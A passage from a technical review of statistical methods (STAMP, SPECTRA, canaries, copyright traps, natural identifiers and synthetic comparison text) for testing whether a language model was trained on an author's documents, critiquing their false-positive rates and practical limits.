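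Developers may well have trained on these popular benchmarks, but the test can't separate that from the effect of rephrasing. A small model rephrasing a question may make it vaguer or introduce a mistake, which lowers the target's confidence whatever its training data. Rastogi and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour machine-written text over human writing, so the test could also miss real training.

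A bag-of-words classifier distinguished original questions from rephrasings with an AUC of 83% or 84% on three benchmarks and 66% on TriviaQA. For the paper abstracts, the AUC was 86%. When both versions were rephrasings with different keys, the AUC was between 51% and 57%.

### One random choice or a thousand

Rastogi and colleagues describe the second group of results as no better than chance, which is fair for three of the five collections. But the AUC was 57% for GSM8K and the abstracts, and guessing would rarely exceed 53% with 1,000 questions per side. This is probably because the researchers chose one public version for each benchmark, so all 1,000 published questions carried the same key. A key makes the same words more likely each time a context recurs, which can give a whole collection a recognisable vocabulary.

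The coin-flip argument relies on a separate draw for every document. If an author makes ten versions of a whole collection and draws one, the draw has only ten possible outcomes and can't by itself justify a p-value below 0.1. The paired t-test can produce a much lower p-value, but only by assuming that no key makes text systematically easier for the target model to predict.

Other research gives reasons to doubt that assumption. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, used a different test, which looked for watermarks in a model's own predictions. One of their two keys consistently gave higher scores than the other, even for models that had not trained on watermarked text. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, tried 50 keys for each method and kept the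 one that behaved best on ordinary text, because some keys produce misleading p-values.

The false-positive checks for STAMP are reassuring but limited. The researchers tested Pythia 1B before its further training. They then tested the further-trained models on documents they had held back from the same collections and watermarked with the same public keys.

| Check | TriviaQA | ARC-C | MMLU | GSM8K | Paper abstracts | Newsletter |
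|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Held-back documents after further training | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

None of these p-values is below 0.05. The lowest, 0.07 for the abstracts, could easily be due to chance, since at least one of twelve independent results would be that low about 58% of the time. But we would also expect a low p-value there if the model had learned some of the key's word preferences from the 500 abstracts in its training data. In that case, a publisher that uses one key for all its magazines might wrongly conclude that a developer had trained on all of them when it had copied only one.

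An author can avoid both problems by using new keys and drawing the published version separately for each document. STAMP allows this, and it takes almost no extra effort. The tester can then use the ranks, as in RepoMark, or a permutation test that swaps labels only among versions of the same document. Either test is valid even if some keys are easier for the model than others. The author also needs to prove that the draws were honest, which they can do with published hashes and a lottery, as for withheld posts.

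### What the author gives up

Readers get a machine's rephrasing instead of what the author wrote. Rastogi and colleagues asked 40 researchers to judge rephrased versions of their own abstracts. Four preferred the new version, 24 found it acceptable, 11 wanted minor changes and one wanted major changes. GPT-4 preferred the rephrasing far more often, in 83% of cases from a larger set, so an author should not leave it to another model to decide whether a rephrasing is acceptable.

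Thirty percent of these researchers would have wanted to correct the text. Correcting only the version about to be published would invalidate the test, because that version would then be more polished than the private ones. The author therefore has to finish editing every version before randomly choosing which one to publish. With five private versions, that means editing six texts instead of one.

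Abstracts are also an easy case, since few people read them for their style. A novelist or poet is unlikely to let a model choose their words, but could make the versions by hand, for example by listing a few hundred places where either of two words would do and tossing a coin for each. Nobody appears to have tested how much evidence such small changes leave in a model trained on prose. Ordinary rephrasing is also a poor choice for computer code, because it can stop a program from working. Fernandez and colleagues found that watermarked rephrasing worked well on books and Wikipedia but much less well on code. RepoMark avoids breaking programs by changing only variable names.

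The method doesn't work on text that is already published. An author could rephrase an old article and put the new version online, but the test would detect only training on the new version.

Rastogi and colleagues argue that any publication effect would be the same for the public and private versions, because both have the same meaning. This is true of names, facts and plot, but not of quotations, which repeat the exact words of the published version. The tester should therefore exclude passages that a search finds quoted elsewhere. Copies on other sites can also put the published version in the training data, as with withheld posts.

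STAMP also needs the target model's token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Some related methods look for the watermark in what the model predicts or writes, so they need no private versions. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) does this using only the model's written answers, but its experiments cover fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a small collection. The watermark's signal is much weaker in a large training set. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on about 10 billion tokens and could not detect watermarked documents that appeared only once. In models trained from scratch, the signal became clear only after about eight repetitions.

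### SPECTRA

Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Perturb Your Data*, criticize STAMP because the author has to store many private versions and because adding the watermark requires control over how a large model selects its tokens. They also consider the evidence too weak for a lawsuit, because the p-values for text inside and outside the training data differ by a factor of about a thousand at most.

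Their alternative, SPECTRA, replaces each document with a paraphrase instead of adding a conventional watermark. Llama 3.1 405B writes ten paraphrases of the document in response to an ordinary prompt. A scoring model that has not been trained on the document then gives each paraphrase a membership score $f$. This score is Min-K%++, a variant of Min-K% Prob that adjusts each token's log-probability for how predictable the text is at that point. SPECTRA chooses one paraphrase at random, strongly favouring those whose scores are close to the original's. The author publishes the chosen paraphrase and keeps the original private.

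For an original $x$ and its published paraphrase $x'$, the tester computes the ratio

$$r(x,x';M) = \frac{f(x';M)}{f(x;M)}$$

under both the target model and the scoring model. The scores are negative, and training on the paraphrase moves its score towards zero, which lowers the ratio. A paired t-test checks whether the ratio is lower under the target model. The scoring model thus stands in for the target as it was before training.

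Shetty and colleagues trained Pythia 410M further on the published paraphrases and 5 billion tokens of other text. They used 500 documents from each of three sources and 216 research papers from a fourth, PeS2o. They also ran STAMP on the same sources, with these p-values:

| Source | SPECTRA, trained | SPECTRA, not trained | STAMP, trained | STAMP, not trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | $10^{-17}$ | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
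| Wikipedia | $4 \times 10^{-19}$ | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Hacker News | $3 \times 10^{-60}$ | 0.59 | 0.0007 | 0.15 |
| PeS2o | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

With a threshold of 0.0001, SPECTRA was right in all eight cases, while STAMP detected none of the training. At the usual threshold of 0.05, STAMP missed the training on two sources and gave a false positive for Wikipedia. The missed detections show that STAMP does not work on every model and kind of text as it did with Pythia 1B, though one false positive in four is weak evidence against it.

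SPECTRA's own p-values are often too low for models that were not trained on the text. Three of the four for the untrained model are 0.02 or lower, which would happen only 2% of the time for each value in a valid test. The extended version of the paper, *Perturb Your Data* (2025), reports the same pattern for five other models that are too old to have been trained on the PeS2o papers. Their p-values range from 0.003 to 0.33, and three are below 0.05. When the researchers replaced Min-K%++ with the ordinary loss, every p-value for the untrained model was below $10^{-10}$.

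The cause is probably that SPECTRA, like PaCoST, compares a human original with a machine paraphrase. The scoring model corrects for this only if both models would have given the same average ratio before training, and two models rarely agree that closely. The selection may add to the problem, because the program matches paraphrases to originals using the scoring model's scores, and the match will be looser under any other model.

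The strict threshold hides this bias but doesn't remove it. A p-value of 0.003 corresponds to a $t$ of about 2.75. If that reflects a real difference between the models, testing four times as many papers would raise $t$ to about 5.5 and lower the p-value to about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, far below the threshold. A large publisher could then falsely accuse a developer.

The paraphrases also change the content and structure of the text. In one example from *Perturb Your Data*, the original article says that a Welsh rugby player captained a hockey club in its first season. The paraphrase calls him "renowned" and adds that he led the club to success. Another paraphrase turns a discussion between several people on Hacker News into a single block of advice.

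SPECTRA could have a valid test if the author kept the unused paraphrases and compared the published one with them. The program selects paraphrases at random with known probabilities, so a tester could repeat the selection many times and check whether the real one stands out. But the probabilities are very uneven. If two paraphrases have ratios on the same side of 1 and one is 0.05 further away, it gets less than 1% of the other's weight, so the selection is often nearly predetermined. Choosing among all ten paraphrases with equal probability would fix this, and the result would be STAMP without watermarks. Shetty and colleagues tried equal probabilities, but they still compared the chosen paraphrases with the originals, and they got a p-value of 0.00002 for Wikipedia text outside the training data.

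## Random strings whose alternatives can be generated later

An author who uses private rephrasings has to prepare the comparison text before publication and store it for years. A random string makes this unnecessary. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article. The site was equally likely to draw any of the other 999,999,999 numbers, so each is valid held-out text. Nobody has to write them down or keep them secret, because a computer can generate as many as the tester needs when a dispute arises. They also can't differ from the published number in topic, date or polish.

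### The rank test

The tester computes the target model's loss on the published string and on the alternatives, then ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest. If the developer trained the model on the article, the published string's loss should be among the lowest. The lemma that justified the test for withheld posts also applies to a string $x$ drawn uniformly from a set $\mathcal{X}$. If the tester counts rank $k$ or better as a sign of training, the false positive rate is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$.

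The proof starts with any model that does not depend on the draw. The model ranks the candidates, and at most $k$ of them can have rank $k$ or better. Since $x$ is equally likely to be any of the candidates, the chance that it has rank $k$ or better is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. This bound holds for every such model, so it also holds on average over the models that training might have produced.

A billion candidates are too many to score, but a random sample is enough. Suppose the tester generates 999 fresh numbers, and the published one has the fifth-lowest loss of the 1,000. If the model wasn't trained on the published number, the chance of it ranking fifth or better is at most 0.5%. Clustering can't distort this result, because a string that appears in 500 articles still comes from a single draw and the test treats it as one.

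The lemma assumes that the author drew the string uniformly at random and that the model is independent of the draw if the developer didn't train on the string. A computer's random number generator satisfies the first assumption, but a person typing a random-looking string does not, because people favour some characters over others. The candidates don't have to be equally likely, though, if the same program generates the alternatives and the published string.

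An author can plant random strings, which researchers call canaries, in the part of a web page's code that browsers don't display. Zhang and colleagues give the example "vR8xJ4tG-603d". Independence failed for Harry Potter because other people wrote about him, but they are unlikely to write about a string like this. A court should ask for the same proof that the string was drawn at random as it would for withheld posts.

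### How often a string must appear

The rank test controls false positives, but it detects training only if the model has memorized the string. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) added the same random string to the end of every document in a collection. They compared a model's loss on that string with its losses on many other random strings, and measured the gap in standard deviations of those losses. A gap of two standard deviations roughly corresponds to the usual 5% threshold.

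The researchers trained small models on 100 million tokens and found that marking more documents strengthened the evidence, although marking more than 200 added little. Longer strings also helped, because an average over more characters varies less from one alternative to another. With 256 marked documents, the evidence weakened as they added more training data to a model with 70 million parameters, but the loss on the string hardly changed for a model with 410 million.

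Wei and colleagues also tried marking the text by replacing some letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, choosing at random for each word. This mark was about as strong as a random string of 20 characters, but a developer can convert the characters back, and when several publishers used the method, their marks weakened one another. Random strings had almost no effect on one another in their experiments. By contrast, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that in fine-tuning, adding other canaries can change how well a model memorises a particular one. This could make the test fail to detect training, but it can't cause a false positive, because the author still draws the canary at random.

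Wei and colleagues tested BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion parameters, using strings that nobody had planted for the purpose. Its training data included much of StackExchange, where programmers often post hashes. They compared frequent hashes with freshly generated strings of the same length, and could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than about 90 times. One hash of 128 characters stood out by ten standard deviations after only 12 occurrences, while hashes of 32 characters gave strong results only after more than 100. Two long hashes gave weak results despite many occurrences because these were all in the same document, so an author should spread a string over many documents.

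The figure of 90 comes from scattered results on one model, whose training corpus contained 341 billion tokens. *Hubble* (2025), which inserted texts at random into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, found that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. If only relative frequency mattered, a string would have to occur about 2,600 times in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, instead of 90. A larger model may need fewer occurrences. *Hubble* also found that models can forget a text that doesn't appear again later in training.

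### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add an invented street to their maps so that they could recognise copies. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to books. The researchers used a language model to generate random sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, and inserted each one between 1 and 1,000 times into a different book from Project Gutenberg. The books then became part of the 3 trillion tokens used to train CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that was trained on each marked book twice.

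Existing tests were barely better than chance on this model, with AUCs of 51% and 52% for books without traps. The next table shows how well the best score distinguished the traps from new sequences generated by the same program.

| Length of the trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 49% | 52% | 52% | 56% |
| 50 tokens | 51% | 51% | 52% | 63% |
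| 100 tokens | 55% | 55% | 64% | 75% |

An AUC of 75% is weak evidence if there is only one trap. On average, about a quarter of the fresh sequences would score better than the trap, so it would rank about 250th among 1,000 candidates, for a p-value of about 0.25. An author therefore needs several different traps. If the scores are roughly normal, seven traps with 1,000 copies each would give an 80% chance of detecting the training at the 5% level. About 25 traps with 100 copies each would give the same chance with 2,500 copies in total instead of 7,000.

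Less predictable sequences made better traps. For 100-token sequences repeated 1,000 times, the AUC rose from about 65% for the most predictable to 80% for the least predictable. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) added canaries of 1, 8 or 32 tokens to the pretraining data of a small model, each 1, 4 or 16 times. It also found that how much the model revealed depended on the kind of canary, as well as on the number of copies.

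These traps are impractical in a printed novel. The books in the experiment averaged 98,000 tokens, so 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap would more than double the length of a typical one. A website's owner can hide the copies in its code and spread them over thousands of pages. Meeus and colleagues placed a trap in an invisible element of a page and confirmed that Apache Nutch, a crawler also used by the web archive Common Crawl, collected it. Later steps that extract a page's main text could still remove it.

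### Filtering and deduplication

Developers usually remove duplicate text before training, which can undermine any method that depends on repetition. Meeus and colleagues consider the risk small for now, because most developers only remove duplicate documents. Removing repeated passages within different documents takes much more computing power. Some developers still do it, typically by deleting repeated runs of 50 tokens or more, which would catch a 100-token trap.

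One solution is to make the copies slightly different. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned CroissantLLM on books that each contained ten copies of a trap. With identical copies, the AUC was 90%. Replacing 4 of about 100 tokens in each of nine copies lowered it only to 87%, and with 32 replacements it was still 68%, compared with 59% for a single copy. Four evenly spaced replacements were enough to keep the shared runs below 50 tokens. Models memorise more easily in fine-tuning than in pretraining, so these AUCs don't indicate what an author could expect.

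In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran three kinds of marks through the same filters, including identical 100-token texts and random ten-character strings. A filter for repeated passages removed about half of the identical texts but missed the random strings because they were too short. Short strings also give the weakest evidence. A filter for near-duplicate documents missed both kinds. The researchers then built a filter for phrases that are unusually frequent or unusually hard to predict, and both kinds stood out clearly. A developer can therefore remove canaries deliberately, even if ordinary cleaning leaves them in place.

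The third kind of mark, an invented fact, passed all the filters. One such fact is that a dish called Heritage Pie comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. A language model describes the dish in many differently worded documents, so no long passage repeats. The author draws each attribute at random from a list, and the alternatives are the same statements with other attributes, such as France instead of Argentina. Four attributes with 50 options each allow 6.25 million combinations.

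A tester can ask the model about an invented fact, without needing token probabilities. Cui and colleagues trained a finished model with 7 billion parameters further on 100 million tokens that included 1,000 documents about an invented pie, then fine-tuned it to answer trivia questions. It gave the pie's attributes correctly 76.5% of the time. The documents made up about 0.5% of the extra training data, which is a large share, since 0.5% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would be 50 billion tokens. When the researchers trained much smaller models from scratch on 100 million tokens, they needed about 256 documents to get a significant result at every document length they tried. The documents also have to stay hidden from readers, who might otherwise believe the fact and repeat it.

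Weinberg (2026), in *SIGIL*, reports that canaries still give an AUC of 86% after a developer paraphrases every document. However, Weinberg trained no model and drew the scores from distributions that already assumed an effect of training, so the result is not evidence that canaries would survive paraphrasing.

### Identifiers already in the text

Planting a string doesn't help with work already online. But some published text contains random strings that its authors included for other reasons. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses these for dataset inference. Its examples are hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Each type has a known format, so a program can generate fresh strings by the same rule.

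The tester first searches the suspect set for such strings and removes duplicates. For each real string, a program generates 127 others of the same type and puts each one into the same surrounding text, up to 256 tokens in total. For example, an excerpt from a biology paper that cites a software version by its hash becomes 128 passages that differ only in the hash. Because the prose is the same in all of them, its difficulty or polish can't affect the comparison.

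The tester then computes several membership scores for every passage and trains a classifier to combine them. When splitting the data to train and test the classifier, the tester keeps each real string together with its alternatives. Finally, the tester ranks each real string among its 128 candidates. If the model was not trained on the suspect set, every rank from 1 to 128 is equally likely. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a set of numbers departs from an expected distribution, checks whether the ranks are spread evenly. Rossi and colleagues conclude that the model was trained on the set if the p-value is below 0.01.

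They found 30,637 identifiers in the Pile and 23,571 in Dolma, the public training corpus of the first OLMo models. These totals cover four types of hash, Ethereum wallet addresses and a random number that appears in Java programs, but not shortened links. The strings are very unevenly distributed:

| Source | Identifiers found |
|---|---|
| Pile, GitHub code | 13,182 |
| Pile, StackExchange | 9,862 |
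| Pile, general web pages | 3,422 |
| Pile, biomedical articles | 225 |
| Pile, court opinions | 15 |
| Pile, Project Gutenberg books | 1 |
| Dolma, RefinedWeb web pages | 16,989 |
| Dolma, research papers | 435 |
| Dolma, books | 2 |

### Results on Pythia and OLMo

Rossi and colleagues tested three Pythia models and one OLMo model, mostly with 100 identifiers at a time. All 31 tests on training data gave p-values of 0.0031 or less. The seven tests on unseen data gave p-values between 0.066 and 0.96, so there were no false positives. Seven tests are too few to measure a low error rate, since a method with a 5% false positive rate would pass all of them about 70% of the time. Some of the seven also used the same strings. The lemma is a better reason to trust the method, if the generator is correct.

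A small mistake in the generator can ruin the test. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately gave the generated strings the wrong letter case, the p-value for unseen data fell to about $10^{-54}$. Strings one character too long or too short did much less harm, with a p-value of 0.34.

The cleaning step is also slightly risky. It discards a real string if a text-only classifier ranks it unusually high or low among its alternatives. This removes strings that aren't random, such as one containing "0123456789", but it also removes some random ones, so the remaining real strings are a little more average than the generated ones. A rule that applies equally to real and generated strings would be safer.

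The number of strings a claimant needs is less clear. If the scores are roughly normal and the tester averages them, an 80% chance of detecting training at the 5% level requires about 10 strings when the AUC is 72%, about 50 when it is 60%, and about 1,200 when it is 52%. For the largest Pythia model, the loss reached an AUC of 72% on the GitHub strings, but no single score exceeded 51% on the StackExchange strings. Yet the p-value was lower for StackExchange (0.0001) than for GitHub (0.0031), the opposite of what one would expect from these AUCs.

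The OLMo results are similarly puzzling. Single scores had AUCs of 50% to 52% on the training strings, about the same as on the unseen ones, but the p-values for training data were 0.0003 or less. Combining the scores may reveal a pattern that no single score shows. Someone should repeat the experiment on many more unseen sets before a claimant relies on 100 strings. Rossi and colleagues also report p-values as low as $10^{-66}$ with only 50 strings, but for a model they had fine-tuned on those strings.

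For text without identifiers, they suggest replacing the numbers in mathematics problems. For example, a program changes 48 friends to 46 and adjusts the solution. The comparison was fair in their experiment because they generated both the training version and the alternatives. But a teacher chose the numbers in a published problem, probably to make the arithmetic easy. A model might therefore assign 48 a higher probability than 46 without having trained on the problem. The same objection applies to prices, dates and ages in an author's existing work.

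### What a detected string proves

Natural identifiers are useful mainly to programmers, technical forums and some scientific publishers. Novels almost never contain one, according to the counts for books. An ISBN can't serve instead, because publishers receive ISBNs in blocks and every online bookshop lists them. A novelist can plant a random string in the next e-book, but repeating a string within one document helps less than repeating it across several.

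Even where identifiers are common, many of them appear on more than one site. The hash in the biology paper, one of Rossi and colleagues' examples, identifies a version of public software, so the software's archive is likely to contain it too. Another of their examples is the file name of a picture on a page about children's parties, and other pages may show the same picture. The MD5 hash of an empty file is an extreme case, found in error messages and code across the web. If a model recognises such a string, the developer trained on some page that contained it, but not necessarily on the claimant's.

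A claimant should therefore use only strings that a web search finds nowhere else, and should commit to that rule before querying the model. The search will still miss pages that have disappeared. A planted string starts out unique, but a site that copies the whole page may copy the hidden string too. If it does, the test can't show where the developer got the text, as with withheld posts.

An author can narrow down the source by using a different string for each place of publication, such as the website, the newsletter and the e-book. If the test detects only the e-book's string, the developer probably trained on a copy of the e-book. However, each string then has fewer copies, which makes it harder to detect. A string shared by 256 articles can show that the developer trained on some of them, but not which ones. A lawsuit over one article would need a string that appears only in that article,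 and that string would be harder to detect than a shared one.

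## Synthetic passages from a model trained on the author's text

Many authors have no random strings in their published work, kept no drafts and withheld no text. For these cases, Zhao and colleagues propose generating the comparison text in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*. A language model learns to imitate the author and then writes new passages, which no developer can have trained on because they did not exist before. A tester can generate new passages for every dispute. A third party can also do this using only the published work, which leaves a dishonest claimant little room to choose misleading held-out text.

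The drawback is that the test compares a person's writing with a machine's, and most of the method is meant to deal with that difference.

### Writing new endings

The tester cuts the author's documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, or about 50 words, shuffles them, and divides them into two groups. The tester then fine-tunes Llama 3 8B on the first group to continue the author's text. In the experiments, the model went through the first group 100 times, and the second group had 2,000 passages. The tester cuts each passage in the second group in half and has the fine-tuned model, called the generator, write a new second half. The real second halves become the suspect set, and the generated ones become the held-out text.

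In one example, the first half of a passage from a medical paper's abstract ends after mentioning 117 patients. In the real ending, 103 of them had follow-up scans, while in the generated one, 45 needed surgery. The generator also split the patients into groups of 76 and 41, which add up to 117.

Because the two endings share a beginning, they start at the same point in a sentence and have the same topic. The passages are short because the generator writes better endings for short sequences. Zhao and colleagues shuffle passages instead of whole documents so that the generator can learn from other parts of the same document. When they left out the cutting and shuffling, or did not compare endings with a shared beginning, the test no longer detected training.

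Every document contributes equally to both sides in this design, so one side can't end up with most of the posts about travel, as could happen with the blogger's withheld posts. Clustering may still matter because some documents are harder to imitate than others. The experiment with Ubuntu chat logs, for example, took up to 2,000 passages from each of only 20 logs.

### Four ways of generating text

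Zhao and colleagues compared four ways of producing held-out text by training two classifiers to distinguish it from the real text. One was a bag-of-words model, and the other was the two-layer GPT-2-style network they had used for the blogger.

| Method | AUC, bag of words | AUC, two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo paraphrases a passage | 76.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo completes a passage | 79.2% | 99.2% |
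| Preference optimization | 50.2% | 58.9% |
| Fine-tuned generator completes a passage | 50.0% | 52.2% |

Even with ten of the author's passages as examples in its prompt, GPT-4 Turbo used words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" far more often than the human writers did. Preference optimization, which repeatedly trains a model to prefer the author's passages to its own latest attempts, evened out the word frequencies but left other patterns that the network could detect.

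Even the best result, an AUC of 52.2%, leaves a shift of about 0.08 standard deviations. If the membership scores differed by that much, comparing 1,000 passages per side would give an expected p-value of about 0.04. In the later experiments, the AUC ranged from 51% to 61% and was above 52.2% for most texts.

Training the generator takes a lot of text. A 100,000-word novel has roughly 130,000 tokens, enough for about 2,000 passages. The test would use all of them, leaving none to train the generator. When Zarzecki and colleagues had only 2,000 documents from each source, a text-only classifier distinguished real from generated endings with an AUC of 79% to 90%. The method therefore suits a prolific columnist or a publisher better than someone who has written only one book.

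### Comparing two classifiers

Ordinary dataset inference would treat any remaining difference between human and machine writing as evidence of training. Zhao and colleagues try to correct for this difference by training two classifiers to tell generated endings from real ones. The first, $c_{\text{text}}$, uses only the words. The second, $c_{\text{comb}}$, also uses the target model's membership scores. If the target model trained on the author's work, the real endings should have lower scores than the words alone would suggest, and the second classifier should do better. Otherwise, the scores should not help, and the two classifiers should do equally well.

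Each classifier learns from 1,000 real and 1,000 generated endings. The tester then applies both to another 1,000 pairs. For an ending $x$, let $c(x)$ be a classifier's estimate of the probability that $x$ is generated. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \mathbb{E}\big[c_{\text{comb}}(x_{\text{gen}})-c_{\text{comb}}(x_{\text{real}})\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[c_{\text{text}}(x_{\text{gen}})-c_{\text{text}}(x_{\text{real}})\big].$$

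Suppose that, for one pair, the text-only classifier gives the generated ending a probability of 0.51 and the real ending 0.48, a gap of 0.03. If the combined classifier gives them 0.54 and 0.47, the gap is 0.07, and the pair contributes the difference, 0.04, to the evidence for training. A one-sided t-test checks whether the average contribution is above zero. Zhao and colleagues repeat the test with different random seeds and correct for the number of runs.

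The direction of the difference also matters because generated endings are usually simpler than human ones, so a model trained on neither often gives the generated endings lower scores. An unrestricted classifier would learn to treat a low score as a sign of machine writing and would outperform the text-only classifier, producing a false positive. Training on the author's work, by contrast, lowers the scores of the real endings.

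Zhao and colleagues therefore allow only positive weights. They pass each weight through the function $\sigma(w) = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. The combined classifier can count a low score only as a sign that an ending is real. If real endings tend to have higher values of a score, the classifier can only reduce that score's weight to near zero. The original form of dataset inference has no such restriction, and adding one might also help with drafts. It would stop the test from treating a printed chapter as training data merely because an editor had made it less predictable.

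### Results for the blogger and the Pile

For the blogger, the membership scores raised the AUC from 53.8% to 55.6% for posts the model had trained on, with a p-value of 0.01. For unseen posts, the AUC rose only to 53.9% from 53.8%, with a p-value of 0.13. At the threshold of 0.05, both results are correct, whereas real withheld posts by the same blogger had produced only false positives.

The calibration was essential. An ordinary t-test on the same kind of generated text gave p-values below 0.001 for both the posts in the training data and the unseen posts, so it would have indicated training either way. The positive weights made less difference. Without them, the p-values were 0.02 for the posts in the training data and 0.08 for the unseen ones. When the held-out text was paraphrases by GPT-4 Turbo, both p-values were 1.0, because the text-only classifier already recognised nearly every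 paraphrase and the membership scores could add little. Badly generated text can therefore cause this test to miss training.

The researchers also tested Pythia 1B on 16 subsets of the Pile. At the 0.05 threshold, the test correctly classified all 16 sets of training texts and all 16 sets of unseen texts. The table shows seven of the subsets, including the four with the lowest p-values for unseen text. Each pair of percentages shows the AUC of the text-only classifier, then the AUC of the combined classifier.

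| Subset | Trained on: AUC | p-value | Unseen: AUC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 56.0% → 56.8% | 0.04 | 54.9% → 52.4% | 1.00 |
| arXiv papers | 53.6% → 59.1% | below 0.001 | 53.1% → 53.3% | 0.74 |
| Philosophy papers | 55.1% → 59.1% | below 0.001 | 61.1% → 56.0% | 0.99 |
| Court opinions | 52.8% → 58.4% | below 0.001 | 51.4% → 53.9% | 0.09 |
| GitHub code | 53.6% → 55.7% | 0.003 | 53.9% → 55.4% | 0.07 |
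| European Parliament | 51.0% → 57.0% | below 0.001 | 51.4% → 53.9% | 0.07 |
| StackExchange | 54.3% → 60.1% | below 0.001 | 53.0% → 55.0% | 0.06 |

According to the paper's text, the p-values for unseen sets are all above 0.1, but its table lists these four between 0.06 and 0.09. There are no false positives at a threshold of 0.05, but there are four in 16 at 0.1, the threshold Maini and colleagues chose for the original test. A valid test would produce four or more about 7% of the time, so this is a warning sign but not proof of a fault. At 0.01, the test would still detect the training on 13 of the 16 subsets, with no false positives.

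A record of no errors in 16 is also weak evidence of a low false positive rate, since a test with a rate of 10% would achieve it about 19% of the time. The published p-values are already corrected upwards for the repeated runs. With ten runs, a corrected value of 0.06 would mean that at least one run had a p-value of about 0.006, which a claimant who ran the test only once could have reported.

### Can membership scores recognise machine writing?

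The calibration assumes that the text-only classifier finds every difference between human and machine writing that the target model's scores could reveal. If it misses one, the combined classifier may do better than the text-only one even if the developer never used the author's work.

The text-only classifier is likely to miss some. It starts with random weights and has to learn the language from 2,000 short endings, while the target model has trained on billions of words. Zhao and colleagues also tried larger classifiers already trained on other text, including Llama 3 8B, but the AUCs were no higher. They attribute this to overfitting, which larger classifiers are prone to with so few examples. A membership score avoids this problem because it uses what the target model has already learned about the language and needs no examples of real and generated text.

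Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, show how closely the two tasks are related. Let $P_M(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to a text and $P_Q(x)$ its probability in human writing generally. They prove that, for an idealised model, the ratio

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

is the best possible statistic both for deciding whether the model was trained on $x$ and for deciding whether the model wrote it. The proof assumes unlimited capacity and a perfect fit to the training data, which no real model has. But the researchers also tested 15 methods on both tasks and found that those that did well on one tended to do well on the other (a rank correlation of 0.66). The best method on both was Binoculars, which its designers had built to detect machine-written text.

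The generator in Zhao and colleagues' test is a different model from the target, but this may not matter much. Koike and colleagues also used two small open models to detect text written by ChatGPT and GPT-4. Min-K% Prob, a membership score, matched or outperformed some strong detectors.

With positive weights, the test does not produce a false positive merely because generated endings are easier to predict, although that difference can still hide real training. A false positive requires generated endings that are harder to predict than one would expect from their wording.

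Invented facts could have this effect. In one court opinion, the generator continued a citation of a Colorado case by adding that the US Supreme Court had declined to review it, with a volume and page number. If the added citation is wrong, a target model trained on other opinions about the case may give it a low probability, but a two-layer network can't detect the error. This might help explain why unseen court opinions had one of the lowest p-values. But Wikipedia articles are also full of facts, and unseen ones had a p-value of 1.00 with both Pythia 1B and the larger OLMo 7B.

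The scores sometimes seem to contain information that the text-only classifier misses, since the combined classifier had the higher AUC on seven of the 16 unseen sets. The gain was 2.5 percentage points for court opinions and European Parliament proceedings, compared with 0.8 for the Wikipedia articles that the model had trained on. Some of these gains may be due to chance, and the test compares average gaps instead of AUCs, but the null hypothesis assumes no real gain.

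On the other nine unseen sets, the membership scores made the classifier worse. For philosophy papers, the AUC fell from 61.1% to 56.0%. This is probably because a score that points in the wrong direction does harm even when its positive weight is small. The drop in performance pushes the p-value for unseen text towards 1, while differences that the text-only classifier misses push it towards 0. These two effects may not cancel for a particular author.

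The balance may also change with the size of the target model. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on 11 of the subsets with Pythia models of four other sizes. For unseen court opinions, the p-value was 0.41 with the smallest model (410 million parameters) and 0.05 with the two largest (2.8 and 6.9 billion). For unseen Hacker News discussions, it fell from 0.94 with the smallest model to 0.24 with the largest. It stayed close to 1 at every size for philosophy papers, and rose from 0.06 to 0.29 for StackExchange. It fell for most of the other subsets, as expected if larger models are better at recognising generated text.

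Model size may not be the cause, because the researchers also changed how much of the data they removed as outliers, from 20% for the smallest model to only 1% for the largest. Choosing this percentage is also a problem for a claimant, who doesn't know the size of a commercial model and can't check the choice against known answers. The tester should at least settle on the percentage before querying the model.

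### What the generator learned from the author

Meta has not published Llama 3's training data, so the generator may have trained on the author's work before the tester fine-tuned it. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility. If the generator reproduces a real ending, the two endings in the pair are the same and provide no evidence. If it reproduces other sentences by the author, the held-out text contains material that the target may have trained on too. Both problems make the test more likely to miss that the target trained on the author's work. The tester can search the generated endings for long matches with the author's work, but should discard the whole pair when there is a match, because removing only the generated ending would make the two sides different.

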